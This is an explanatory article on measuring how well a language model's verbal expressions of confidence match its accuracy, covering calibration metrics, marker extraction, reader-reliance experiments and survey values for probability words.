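# Scoring how well a language model's hedges match its accuracy

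## What it means to score a hedge

Language models often attach expressions of confidence to their answers, such as "probably", "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure, but". Scoring these expressions means checking whether they match the model's accuracy, usually by counting how many of the answers that carry them are right. Psychologists and intelligence analysts have studied what people understand by words like "likely" since at least the 1960s, and statisticians have long had formulas for grading forecasts given as percentages. Grading a model's "probably" requires both kinds of work, because the word has to be converted to a number before most of the formulas can be applied.

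*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a model for the capital of Mauritania. The model might answer "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." Linguists call phrases like "I'm 100% certain" and "I'm not sure, maybe" epistemic markers, which are words that signal how sure the speaker is. Markers that raise the expressed confidence are strengtheners, and those that lower it are hedges, which Zhou and colleagues call "weakeners". An answer with no marker is a plain answer.

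Nouakchott is the capital, so all three answers are correct, but we can't judge from that alone which wording was right. People who are unsure are often right, so a hedge on a correct answer is not in itself an error. One wrong answer refutes "100% certain", but weaker wordings have to be tested over many answers. If a model has written "I'm not sure, maybe" 200 times, the phrase looks fair if 60 of those answers were right, but it understates the model's accuracy if 190 were. Plain answers need the same check, because readers do not treat them as neutral. Participants in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues chose to rely on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with a strengthener.

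### Calibration, and three ways to measure confidence

Suppose for a moment that the model gives percentages. Its confidence is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, write the condition as

p(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂

where ŷ is the model's answer, y the correct answer and p̂ the stated confidence. No real model meets this exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short. Ten invented answers are enough to show how. The model gives 90% confidence to five of them and gets four right. It gives 60% to the other five and gets two right.

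Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is a group of answers, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. For the ten answers, ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

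The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the ten answers, the Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

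AUROC = P(p₊ > p₋) + ½ × P(p₊ = p₋)

where p₊ is the confidence of the correct answer and p₋ that of the wrong one. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. In 12 of them the correct answer has the higher confidence and 10 are ties, so AUROC = (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

These measures can give sharply different results. If the model had given 60% to every one of the ten answers, its ECE would be a perfect 0, since six of ten were right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because identical confidences can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score would get slightly worse, at 0.24. Subtracting ten points from each of the original confidences lowers ECE from 0.15 to 0.05 but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. A model can therefore have a good ECE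 without its confidence helping a user pick out the bad answers, or a good AUROC even if the answers it gives 90% aren't right 90% of the time.

### Why a word needs a value first

These formulas take numbers, so someone has to assign a probability to a word like "probably" before it can be scored. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with "probably" and 60 of them are right. If "probably" means 75%, the model is overconfident by 15 points. If it means 60%, the model is perfectly calibrated, and if it means 50%, the model is underconfident by 10 points. An ECE or Brier score for verbal hedges therefore always depends on both the model's answers and the probabilities assigned to the words.

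Different dictionaries can assign very different probabilities to the same hedge. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review. This difficulty has probably shaped the research. In the 53 papers on verbalized uncertainty that Ulmer and colleagues collected, 61% of the methods use numbers, which are simple to extract and evaluate, and only 19% let the model work uncertainty markers into its answer the way a person would.

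AUROC needs only a ranking of the words, but that ranking also comes from the dictionary. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human values for 115 markers from earlier psychological studies and applied them to answers by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance. They then replaced each marker's human value with a number fitted to best predict which of the model's answers were correct. On questions they had not used for the fitting, AUROC rose to around 0.6. AUROC depends only on order, so the two dictionaries must have ranked the answers differently.

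### Three comparisons that share a name

Scoring a hedge requires choosing both the dictionary and what to compare the word with. Papers make at least three different comparisons and often use the same terms, "confidence" and "calibration", for them.

For a user's safety, the important comparison is between the probability a reader infers from a hedge and the accuracy of the answers. Researchers usually estimate that probability with the survey value, the average probability that people assign to a phrase when asked. Zhou and colleagues are referring to this comparison when they write of markers "as perceived by users". A model fails it when people who take its hedges at face value misjudge how often it is right.

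Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, score hedges without considering how readers interpret them. They measure the share of a model's answers containing a given marker that are correct, here called marker accuracy, and check whether it stays the same on new questions. They argue that people don't fully agree on what these words mean either, so a model that uses them differently from us could still be informative if its usage is stable. This seems right, but it assumes the user knows how accurate the model has been with each marker, and someone who opens a chatbot to ask about Mauritania doesn't know that.

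Other work compares the hedge with the model's internal confidence rather than its accuracy. Researchers commonly estimate this confidence by sampling consistency, which means asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the new answers agree with the original. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the faithfulness of a response as 1 minus the average gap between how decisive each claim sounds and how confident the model is in it. A model that gives the same wrong date every time without hedging is therefore perfectly faithful, while one whose answers vary between two dates scores below 1 if it states either date flatly, even the right one.

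This comparison still involves a human reader, because Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability that someone would give to the claim from the wording alone. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, remove the human reader from the score. They give each marker the average internal confidence that the model has when it uses that marker, then test whether this value stays stable across sets of questions. A model might use "perhaps" unlike any human and still pass, if the word always went with the same level of internal confidence.

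Consider, then, a model that writes "perhaps" whenever its answers are 90% accurate. Suppose that readers take "perhaps" to mean 40%, and that the word was attached to answers with the same 90% accuracy last month. The internal confidence could lie almost anywhere, so the table gives two cases: in one, 19 of 20 repeated answers agree with the original, and in the other only 9 of 20 do. (The second case is odd but possible, if the model's preferred answer is usually right while its sampled answers scatter.)

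| Comparison | The two numbers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader's number against accuracy | 0.40 and 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Past marker accuracy against new accuracy | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0 |
| Reader's number against internal confidence, stable answers | 0.40 and 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Reader's number against internal confidence, scattered answers | 0.40 and 0.45 | 0.05 |

An engineer with access to the record can easily use this model's "perhaps", but an ordinary reader will discard many good answers because of it. Neither can tell from the text whether the model is faithful.

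Real models show this kind of split. In the human table of Duan and colleagues, "very likely" is 0.853, but the value they fitted to GPT-4o's answers on a set of science questions is 0.355. For "likely", the values are 0.655 and 0.000. The fitted values are the numbers that together best predicted correctness, under a penalty that pulls similar phrases toward similar values. They are not measured accuracies, so the zero does not mean that every "likely" answer was wrong. Still, a user who applied the human table to this model would have trusted "very likely" far more than the fit supports.

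The terminology in these papers can obscure whether a result compares hedges with accuracy or with internal confidence. Duan and colleagues describe their fitted values as the confidence that GPT-4o expresses, although they fitted them using only whether answers were right or wrong. Liu, Zong and colleagues begin by asking whether markers reflect a model's "intrinsic confidence", then define "marker confidence" as observed accuracy. Both measures are reasonable, but a change in a marker's accuracy between datasets does not establish that the model misreports its internal state. Its internal confidence may be the same on both datasets while its answers are wrong more often on one.

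### Where the question came from

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff later asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent had meant about 65/35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department had read the phrase as much lower. He then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the text the same question, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

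Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, and soon saw that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could bear or a reader could take in. The second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps between certainty and impossibility:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
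| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |

Kent gave "possible" no number. He wanted to reserve it for things that were neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted it used without a modifier, which would rule out "serious possibility". He also had to decide how to treat two markers used together, a problem that also arises when scoring a chatbot. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives 56% for "we believe it likely", which no writer intends. Kent would have counted only "likely", while Duan and colleagues average the values.

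The scheme met inertia, laughter and some principled resistance from colleagues whom Kent called the "poets", and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. In a note to a later republication of Kent's essay, the CIA concedes that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which followed the essay in the same journal, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms. Kent wanted writer and reader to have the same number in mind. Calibration instead concerns whether three in four of the events called "probable" then took place.

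Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) brought the term "linguistic calibration" to conversational models in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They used it to mean that a model's expressed doubt or confidence matches the likelihood that its answer is wrong or right, and distinguished it from "probabilistic calibration", which concerns a network's numerical confidence. They studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk. Human annotators judged whether its answers to trivia questions were correct and how confident they sounded. BlenderBot answered under 5% of the questions correctly and about 29% confidently, and only about 14% of the confident answers were correct.

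Mielke and colleagues then trained a separate predictor to estimate, from the chatbot's internal representations, the chance that an answer was right. Its ECE was 0.018, so the representations contained information about correctness that the chatbot's wording had not conveyed. When they used the predictor to choose the wording, 38.9% of confident answers were correct. The chatbot also sounded confident far less often, in 72 of 3,793 test answers, down from 1,062. It still answered the other questions, but mostly with an expression of doubt, and 895 of the 1,062 formerly confident answers became hedged ones. The study sorted answers into a few levels of confidence and counted the correct ones in each, without giving any word a numerical value. These counts are enough to show that confident wording became more informative, but it was still not safe to take at face value, because about six of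 every ten confident answers were wrong.

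## Collecting answers and finding how sure they sound

To score a model's hedges, researchers first collect its answers. They can ask ordinary questions and see whether the model hedges, or they can tell it to hedge. This choice affects what the score measures.

### Unasked and requested hedges

The hedges users see are mostly ones they didn't ask for, but these may be rare. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. They found markers in only 5% of answers when the prompt contained just the question, and in 65% when it asked for expressions of confidence. At 5%, 1,000 questions yield 50 marked answers, and if those contain 20 different phrases, there are too few to estimate the accuracy of each phrase. Those models are now old, so anyone scoring a current model should first measure how often it hedges unasked.

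Asking a model for hedges solves the shortage, but it also affects the wording. Zhou and colleagues wrote 49 prompts with the help of crowdworkers and GPT-3.5. Many were balanced, asking for "a hedge or a booster", and were paired with a version that reversed the order. Others asked for one tone, such as "Incorporate pauses and hesitations while discussing the rationale behind your choice", which was paired with a prompt asking for confidence. A model that follows the hesitation prompt will sound unsure even of an answer it gets right every time. Requests also produce phrases that few people would use in conversation, such as "certainty level: high", which was the sixth most common strengthener in the collection.

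Liu and Cohan use a system prompt to request short answers with at most one marker per sentence. They describe it as requesting a marker when the model is uncertain, but its wording is "your hedged answer", without that condition. They also tried telling the model in the prompt that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. With that prompt, the internal confidence of Llama 3.1 8B varied much less from one marker to another (the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.29 to 0.13). A score for requested hedges therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

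Hedges that a model adds without being asked also depend on the prompt. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked the models for a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation without mentioning confidence. When they retold the same dilemmas in the third person, the explanations contained fewer hedges and more expressions of certainty.

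I expect most projects to need both collections, ideally on the same questions. Answers collected without asking for confidence show what a user gets, while those collected with the request show whether the model can grade its confidence in words at all. Some researchers instead give the model a fixed list of phrases to choose from. This makes the markers trivial to find but shows little about how the model expresses confidence without a list.

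However they collect answers, researchers should keep the full text and check that the length limit hasn't cut off the end, which may contain a hedge such as "but I'm not sure". Liu and Cohan normally allowed 256 tokens (word fragments), but raised the limit to 512 for models whose reasoning they could not switch off.

### A word list and its rules

The simplest way to find markers is to search for words on a list. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva print theirs in full. It is short, and they built it for explanations of moral judgments rather than for factual answers:

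| Type | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Hedges | seem\*, appear\*, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain |
| Strengtheners | clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely |

The asterisk allows any ending, so "seem\*" also matches "seems" and "seemingly". The other entries match whole words only, so "may" does not match "maybe". Matching ignores capitalization. The program first strips any verdict label from the start of the explanation and skips explanations of fewer than 20 words.

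The list also has a negation window. For each match, the program looks at the three words immediately before it. If it finds "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" there, it drops the match. It does not turn a negated strengthener into a hedge. The score for an explanation is

Net stance = 100 × (strengtheners − hedges) / number of words

so a 50-word explanation with one "clearly" and three hedges scores 100 × (1 − 3) / 50 = −4.

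Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but read 200 random occurrences of these words and found that none was a hedge. In a sentence like "Your reaction is reasonable", the word is a direct moral judgment. They also left out "would" and "should", which usually expressed obligation or a hypothetical, and connectives such as "however". They warn that these decisions may not suit other subjects.

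Some of the rules don't suit short factual answers. The program would skip "It's probably Nouakchott" because it has only three words, and the minimum is 20. Without that minimum, it would score −33, while the same "probably" in a 100-word answer would score −1. For questions with one short answer, recording which marker goes with the answer makes more sense than counting markers per 100 words. The list also has no entry for "I'm not sure", the most common hedge in the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected. They built their own list of 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges by reading model output and writing a search pattern for each expression they found.

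### Sentences that fool the rules

The answers in this table are invented. The middle column applies van Nuenen and Sachdeva's matching rules literally, ignoring the 20-word minimum.

| Answer | Matches kept | What the wording does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I'm not certain it's Nouakchott. | None | Hedges the answer |
| It's not definitely Nouakchott. | None | Hedges the answer |
| No, it's definitely Nouakchott. | None | Strengthens the answer |
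| I would not go so far as to say it's definitely Nouakchott. | 1 strengthener | Hedges the answer |
| It's Nouakchott, which may be the largest city in the Sahara. | 1 hedge | Hedges a side remark |
| One old atlas has "possibly Saint-Louis", but it's Nouakchott. | 1 hedge | Quotes someone else's hedge |
| It's Nouakchott. You may also want to read about its port. | 1 hedge | Makes a polite suggestion |
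| It's Nouakchott. AI answers may contain errors. | 1 hedge | Adds a standard disclaimer |
| It seems it's definitely Nouakchott. | 1 hedge, 1 strengthener | Unclear |

Negation causes the first four errors. The matcher misses "not certain" because the list contains "certainly" and "uncertain" but not "certain". The negation window discards "not definitely", which is better than counting it as a strengthener but still marks a hedged answer as plain. Counting negated strengtheners as hedges would fix this error, but it would also count "No, it's definitely Nouakchott" as a hedge. A wider window would catch "I would not go so far as to say", but it would also catch more negations unrelated to the marker. Adding whole phrases to the list, such as "not certain" and "not entirely sure", helps more than adjusting the window.

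To handle the remark about the Sahara, the researcher has to identify the clause that contains the answer and keep only the markers that apply to it. Splitting the text into sentences doesn't help, because the answer and the hedged remark are in the same sentence. For long answers, the researcher has to treat each claim separately.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quoted text in because quotations were rare in their explanations and seemed to have little effect on the totals. That assumption would be risky for a system that quotes web pages. Polite uses of "may" and "could" are harder to remove by rule, although they often occur in sentences that don't contain the answer.

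A disclaimer that follows every answer doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can find such disclaimers by searching the collection for text that recurs word for word. I would remove them before scoring the markers but report how often they occurred, since users still read them. Refusals need their own category because they contain no answer to mark right or wrong. The second most common hedge in Zhou and colleagues' collection, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", is a refusal when no answer follows it.

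When a sentence contains two markers, they can cancel out in the simple count. "It seems it's definitely Nouakchott" has a net stance of 0, the same as a plain answer. Kent would count one marker, Duan and colleagues average the two, and Liu and Cohan discard the sentence. Liu and Cohan probably lose few answers this way, because their prompt asks for at most one marker, but discarding such sentences could remove a lot of ordinary speech when the prompt doesn't ask for markers. Phrases like "I'm fairly certain" cause a similar problem within a single marker, because a pattern that matches only "certain" will group them with the strongest expressions.

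### Using a language model to read the answers

A language model can handle many of these sentences without a rule for each. Liu and Cohan split every response into sentences, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with one prompt to extract the markers and another to standardise them, merging markers with essentially the same form. They then kept only markers that a model had used at least ten times in a task.

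They compared the extraction with 300 samples labelled by hand and found a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.0. Precision is the share of extracted markers that are real, and recall is the share of real markers that the extractor finds:

precision = true finds / (true finds + false finds)

recall = true finds / (true finds + missed markers)

These results are very good, but they concern only extraction, and merging can also go wrong. If the second prompt groups "I'm fairly sure" with "I'm sure", every later calculation will count them as one marker, even though the extractor found both correctly. Researchers should check the merged groups separately and publish them with the prompts and the exact model version. A word list is cruder, but anyone can rerun it and get the same matches.

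Rating the whole answer avoids having to pick out markers. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) compared how well several models rate assertiveness, meaning how forcefully a text makes its claims. They measured each model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between its ratings and the reference ratings in a test set. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on scores rounded to one decimal place had the lowest error. They also surveyed 467 people, chosen to represent the US population, because an automatic rating only matters to users if it matches how assertive the text sounds to them. According to Liu and Cohan's review, later work on faithfulness rates answers for decisiveness in a similar way.

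A whole-answer rating covers plain answers automatically and can account for tone, double markers and roundabout phrases. But if the rating falls from 0.8 to 0.6, we can't tell whether the rater reacted to "probably", a disclaimer or a hedge on something irrelevant. The rating also has to be converted to a probability, because an assertiveness of 0.8 isn't a probability of 80%.

| Method | Works best for | Main weakness |
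| --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | Counting known phrases in a way others can repeat | Misses context and unlisted phrases |
| Language-model extraction | Finding which marker goes with which claim | Merging errors, and results that may change with the model |
| Whole-answer rating | Long answers and answers without markers | Can't show which words caused the rating |

For short factual answers, I would extract confidence markers with both a language model and a word list, then read the answers where the two disagree.

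### Checking the extraction by hand

Researchers need to check any of these methods against human labels, and how they draw the sample affects which errors they find. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly took 100 random matches from their search patterns, judged them by hand and revised the patterns. After six rounds, over 90% of the matches were accurate. Checking matches can reveal false ones, but not markers that the patterns missed. To find those, someone has to read answers in which the program found nothing.

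The sample should also resemble the answers that the researchers want to score. An extractor might find every real marker but also wrongly report one in 3% of the answers that have none. If 800 of 1,000 answers carry a marker, it makes 6 false finds and its precision is 99%. If only 50 carry one, it makes about 28 false finds and its precision drops to 64%. High precision on answers where the model was asked to hedge therefore may not carry over to answers where it wasn't.

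A reasonable procedure is to draw a few hundred answers at random, add extra examples of rare markers, and have two people label them separately. The labelers should record the marker, whether it raises or lowers confidence, and whether it applies to the answer. Ideally, they don't know which answers were correct, since that could affect how they read an ambiguous phrase. Researchers should compute precision and recall from the random sample alone, or reweight the full set to correct for the added examples. If they revise their rules after seeing the errors, they need a fresh sample for the final figures.

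Percentage agreement between the two people can be misleading when nearly every answer gets the same label. In another check by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two reviewers judged whether rewritten dilemmas had passed a set of tests. The reviewers agreed on 94% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was −0.02. Almost everything had passed, so the reviewers would have agreed about as often by chance. Markers that occur in 5% of answers could easily produce the same pattern, so it is more informative to print the counts of agreements and disagreements.

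Recall is also worth computing separately for right and wrong answers. If 100 answers are hedged and 50 of them are right, an extractor that misses 20 of the wrong ones will leave 80, and the hedged answers will seem to be 62.5% accurate instead of 50%. The overall recall of 80% doesn't show whether the accuracy estimate is too high or too low.

### How readers treat plain answers

In a typical collection of answers from a model that wasn't asked how sure it was, most may be plain answers, with no markers. The best reason not to ignore them comes from the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier, a game in which an AI agent called Marvin helps people answer trivia questions about capital cities. The questions were among the hardest on a quiz site, so that participants would have to judge Marvin by its wording and not by their own knowledge.

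In the control setting, 25 participants each saw 106 questions with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...". They decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time after a strengthener, 86.3% after a plain opening and 9.5% after a hedge.

The results also show why the middle of the scale is difficult. Participants relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, "I'm fairly certain it's" 64% and "I'm pretty certain it's" 80%. Zhou and colleagues put markers between hedges and strengtheners in a separate class, "weakened strengtheners", and found that people varied greatly in how they treated them. With 25 participants, one person's choice changes a phrase's reliance rate by 4 percentage points, so small differences between phrases aren't meaningful.

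Three more groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In the calibrated version, strengtheners always came with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

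In the overconfident version, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds included strengtheners, and the remaining 30 rounds were calibrated. Participants made the right choice in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones, so they never caught up with the calibrated group. A third group saw five correct answers with hedges instead. They did worse at first, at 66%, but reached 98% in the later rounds, so the needless hedges did less lasting harm than the confident errors.

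This is a small experiment with US participants and one kind of question, and "lasting" here means 30 rounds of a game. Zhou and colleagues also removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which may make the remaining readers look more skilled than average. Their claim that overconfidence changed how people treated hedges is harder to assess, because they report 9% reliance on hedges after the errors but give the control figure as 3% in one place and 9.5% in another. That discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that participants relied on plain answers and strengtheners almost equally, and far more than on hedges.

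### Three ways to score plain answers

Researchers can drop plain answers (those with no hedge), put them in their own category or assign them a high confidence. How they treat plain answers can easily affect the score more than any choice about the hedged ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 say "perhaps" and 950 are plain. Based on a survey, "perhaps" is assigned a confidence of 40%. Of the hedged answers, 20 (40%) are right, and of the plain answers, 665 (70%) are right.

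| Treatment of plain answers | Share of output scored | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 5% | ECE = 0 |
| Give them their own category | 100% | Plain 70% right, "perhaps" 40% right |
| Assign them 80% confidence | 100% | ECE = 0.095 |
| Assign them 90% confidence | 100% | ECE = 0.19 |

Dropping the plain answers gives an ECE of 0, but that score covers only 5% of the output. It may be fine for a study of what "perhaps" means when this model writes it, but it would be badly misleading as a description of the model. A user who takes plain answers to be 90% reliable will find them wrong far more often than an ECE of 0 suggests.

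Putting plain answers in a separate category avoids having to invent a number for them. It shows directly that the hedged answers are less accurate than the plain ones, but not whether readers expect the plain ones to be right 70% of the time. Liu and Cohan use this approach. They ranked each model's markers by internal confidence and measured how consistent the ranking was across datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rank correlation was 0.86 with the plain category and 0.39 without it. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27, while for Qwen3-1.7B it barely changed. For most models, much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so anyone using a separate category should report results both with and without it.

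Assigning a high value comes closest to the reader's point of view, but the experiment with Marvin doesn't show what that value should be. The 86.3% is how often people relied on an answer with a plain opening, not the probability they gave to the answer being right. Under the scoring rule in the later games, relying on Marvin improves a participant's score on average whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong, so a participant who thought each plain answer was 60% likely to be right should rely on every one. The value has to come from asking readers for probabilities. Until someone has done that for the kind of answer in question, it is safer to report the score for several values, as in the table.

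AUROC is less sensitive to this choice. In this example, it is 0.53 whether plain answers get a value of 70% or 90%, as long as that value is higher than the one for "perhaps". A user could learn something from the hedge, but it is too rare to separate most of the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Readers respond to length as well

Plain answers also range from a single word to a paragraph of reasoning, and readers don't treat these alike. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked for the probability that each was correct. With the models' default explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

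In a second experiment with 179 participants, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and also varied the length of the responses. The shortest responses gave only the answer and one of these phrases, with a median of 9 words, while the long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115. Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", but it also rose with length. The extra text did not help them judge correctness, with a mean AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses.

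Both AUROC figures are low partly by design, because the wording in this experiment was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The comparison between lengths is still informative, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, since the request for doubt also changed the content. In one physics question, the long "not sure" version gave reasons to doubt a correct answer.

Steyvers and colleagues then used these ratings to simulate a system that chooses its wording according to the model's internal probability. They set two thresholds on that probability and kept only the ratings where the participant had seen the matching level of confidence. Calibration and AUROC were both better than with the default explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose answers themselves. Their accuracy did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects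 to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

Because an answer's length affects how sure it sounds, a value obtained for "I'm not sure" on its own may not apply to the same phrase at the start of a 115-word explanation. Researchers should record the length of each answer along with its marker, and compare markers among answers of similar length when they have enough such answers. If they ask readers to rate numerically how sure the wording sounds, they should show them at least some complete answers as well as isolated phrases.

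## Getting numbers from surveys of readers

The most direct way to learn what probability readers take from "likely" is to ask them. Psychologists have asked students, nurses, auditors and cancer patients since the 1960s, and researchers can use the answers to score a language model's hedges. But the answers depend on how the psychologists asked and what the word described, and neither quite matches a chatbot answering a question.

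### Asking for a number, a range or a curve

The simplest method is to ask people for one probability per phrase and average the answers. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, did this with 188 people and 41 words and phrases. The method is quick, but someone who would call anything from 60% to 85% "likely" has to pick one number, and people tend to pick round ones. Kucharski (2026), in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than half of the percentages were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. One participant in five gave only rounded numbers. If the averages for two phrases differ by 2 or 3 points, rounding alone may explain the difference.

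Asking for a range shows how widely a word's meaning can vary for a single reader. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, had psychology students give both the single number that best represented each of 18 phrases and the range of numbers it could stand for. The students also chose the phrases that suited 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. The three methods agreed closely, so one number per phrase is probably enough for a project that needs only an average.

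A membership curve is more detailed than a range because it shows how well a word fits each probability. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) gave each probability a value from 0, where the word doesn't apply at all, to 1, where it definitely applies. They estimated the curves with a form of paired comparison. In the basic version of that method, a person sees many pairs of probabilities and judges which one in each pair the word describes better.

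Here is an invented curve for one reader's "probable":

| Probability p | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership μ(p) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

To score a hedge with this curve, the researcher still has to reduce it to one number. That can be the peak, which is 70%, or the weighted average:

v = Σ p × μ(p) / Σ μ(p) = 2.07 / 2.9 = 71%

The average and the peak are close here. They differ more for a phrase like "almost certain", whose curve can't extend past 100%, so the average falls below the peak.

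A curve like this shows how vague a word is for one person, not how much people disagree about its meaning. Two readers might each have a narrow curve for "possible", one near 5% and the other near 50%. Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal comparison of subjective probabilities*, found extreme differences between people's vocabularies for probability, but also that a phrase's rank within someone's vocabulary predicts its meaning well. If Anna's third-strongest phrase is "likely" and Ben's is "probable", they probably mean similar things.

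### The main surveys and their values

In Lichtenstein and Newman's survey, the average was 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely". These add up to 90% rather than 100%, so the two phrases are not mirror images. Duan and colleagues quote an average of 72% for plain "likely" from the same survey.

Ruth Beyth-Marom's *How Probable Is Probable?* (1982) is the usual source for ranges. According to Duan and colleagues, the middle half of her respondents placed "likely" between 55% and 85%. The counts in their table suggest that she had about 27 respondents for most phrases. A later paper on grading vague forecasts, *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, gives her spread for "likely" as 30% to 80%. That can't be the full range of the same answers, because a quarter of them would have to be 85% or higher. The original paper is therefore the better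 source for her figures.

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average percentages that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and the studies differed in their instructions and contexts. For most expressions, the averages still varied only modestly between studies, so Mosteller and Youtz suggested that people could agree on fixed values. "Possible" was an exception, because it meant distinctly different things to different people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which used the collection as a benchmark for language models, gives its average as about 37%. At the extremes, "always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95%, and "never" and "impossible" 1%.

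Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule of thumb for "very" and for negations such as "un-" and "not". Adding "very" halves a phrase's distance from its end of the scale, and negation puts the phrase at half its original distance from the opposite end. "Likely", at 72%, is 28 points below 100%, so the rule gives 86% for "very likely" and 14% for "unlikely". Starting from 79% for "quite likely", it gives 10.5% for "quite unlikely", and Lichtenstein and Newman found 11%. The rule is reasonable for filling a gap in a dictionary, but a surveyed value is better when one exists.

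The most systematic collection is by Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*. They searched four databases and selected 21 studies, published from 1967 to 2018, with between 11 and 683 participants each. They pooled the averages for the 35 expressions that at least four studies covered. "Possible" appears in 22 sets of results, "probable" in 19 and "likely" in 18. The pooled averages run from 7.24% for "impossible" to 94.79% for "definite". The largest gap between neighbouring expressions is between "perhaps" (50.05%) and "reasonably possible" (62.22%).

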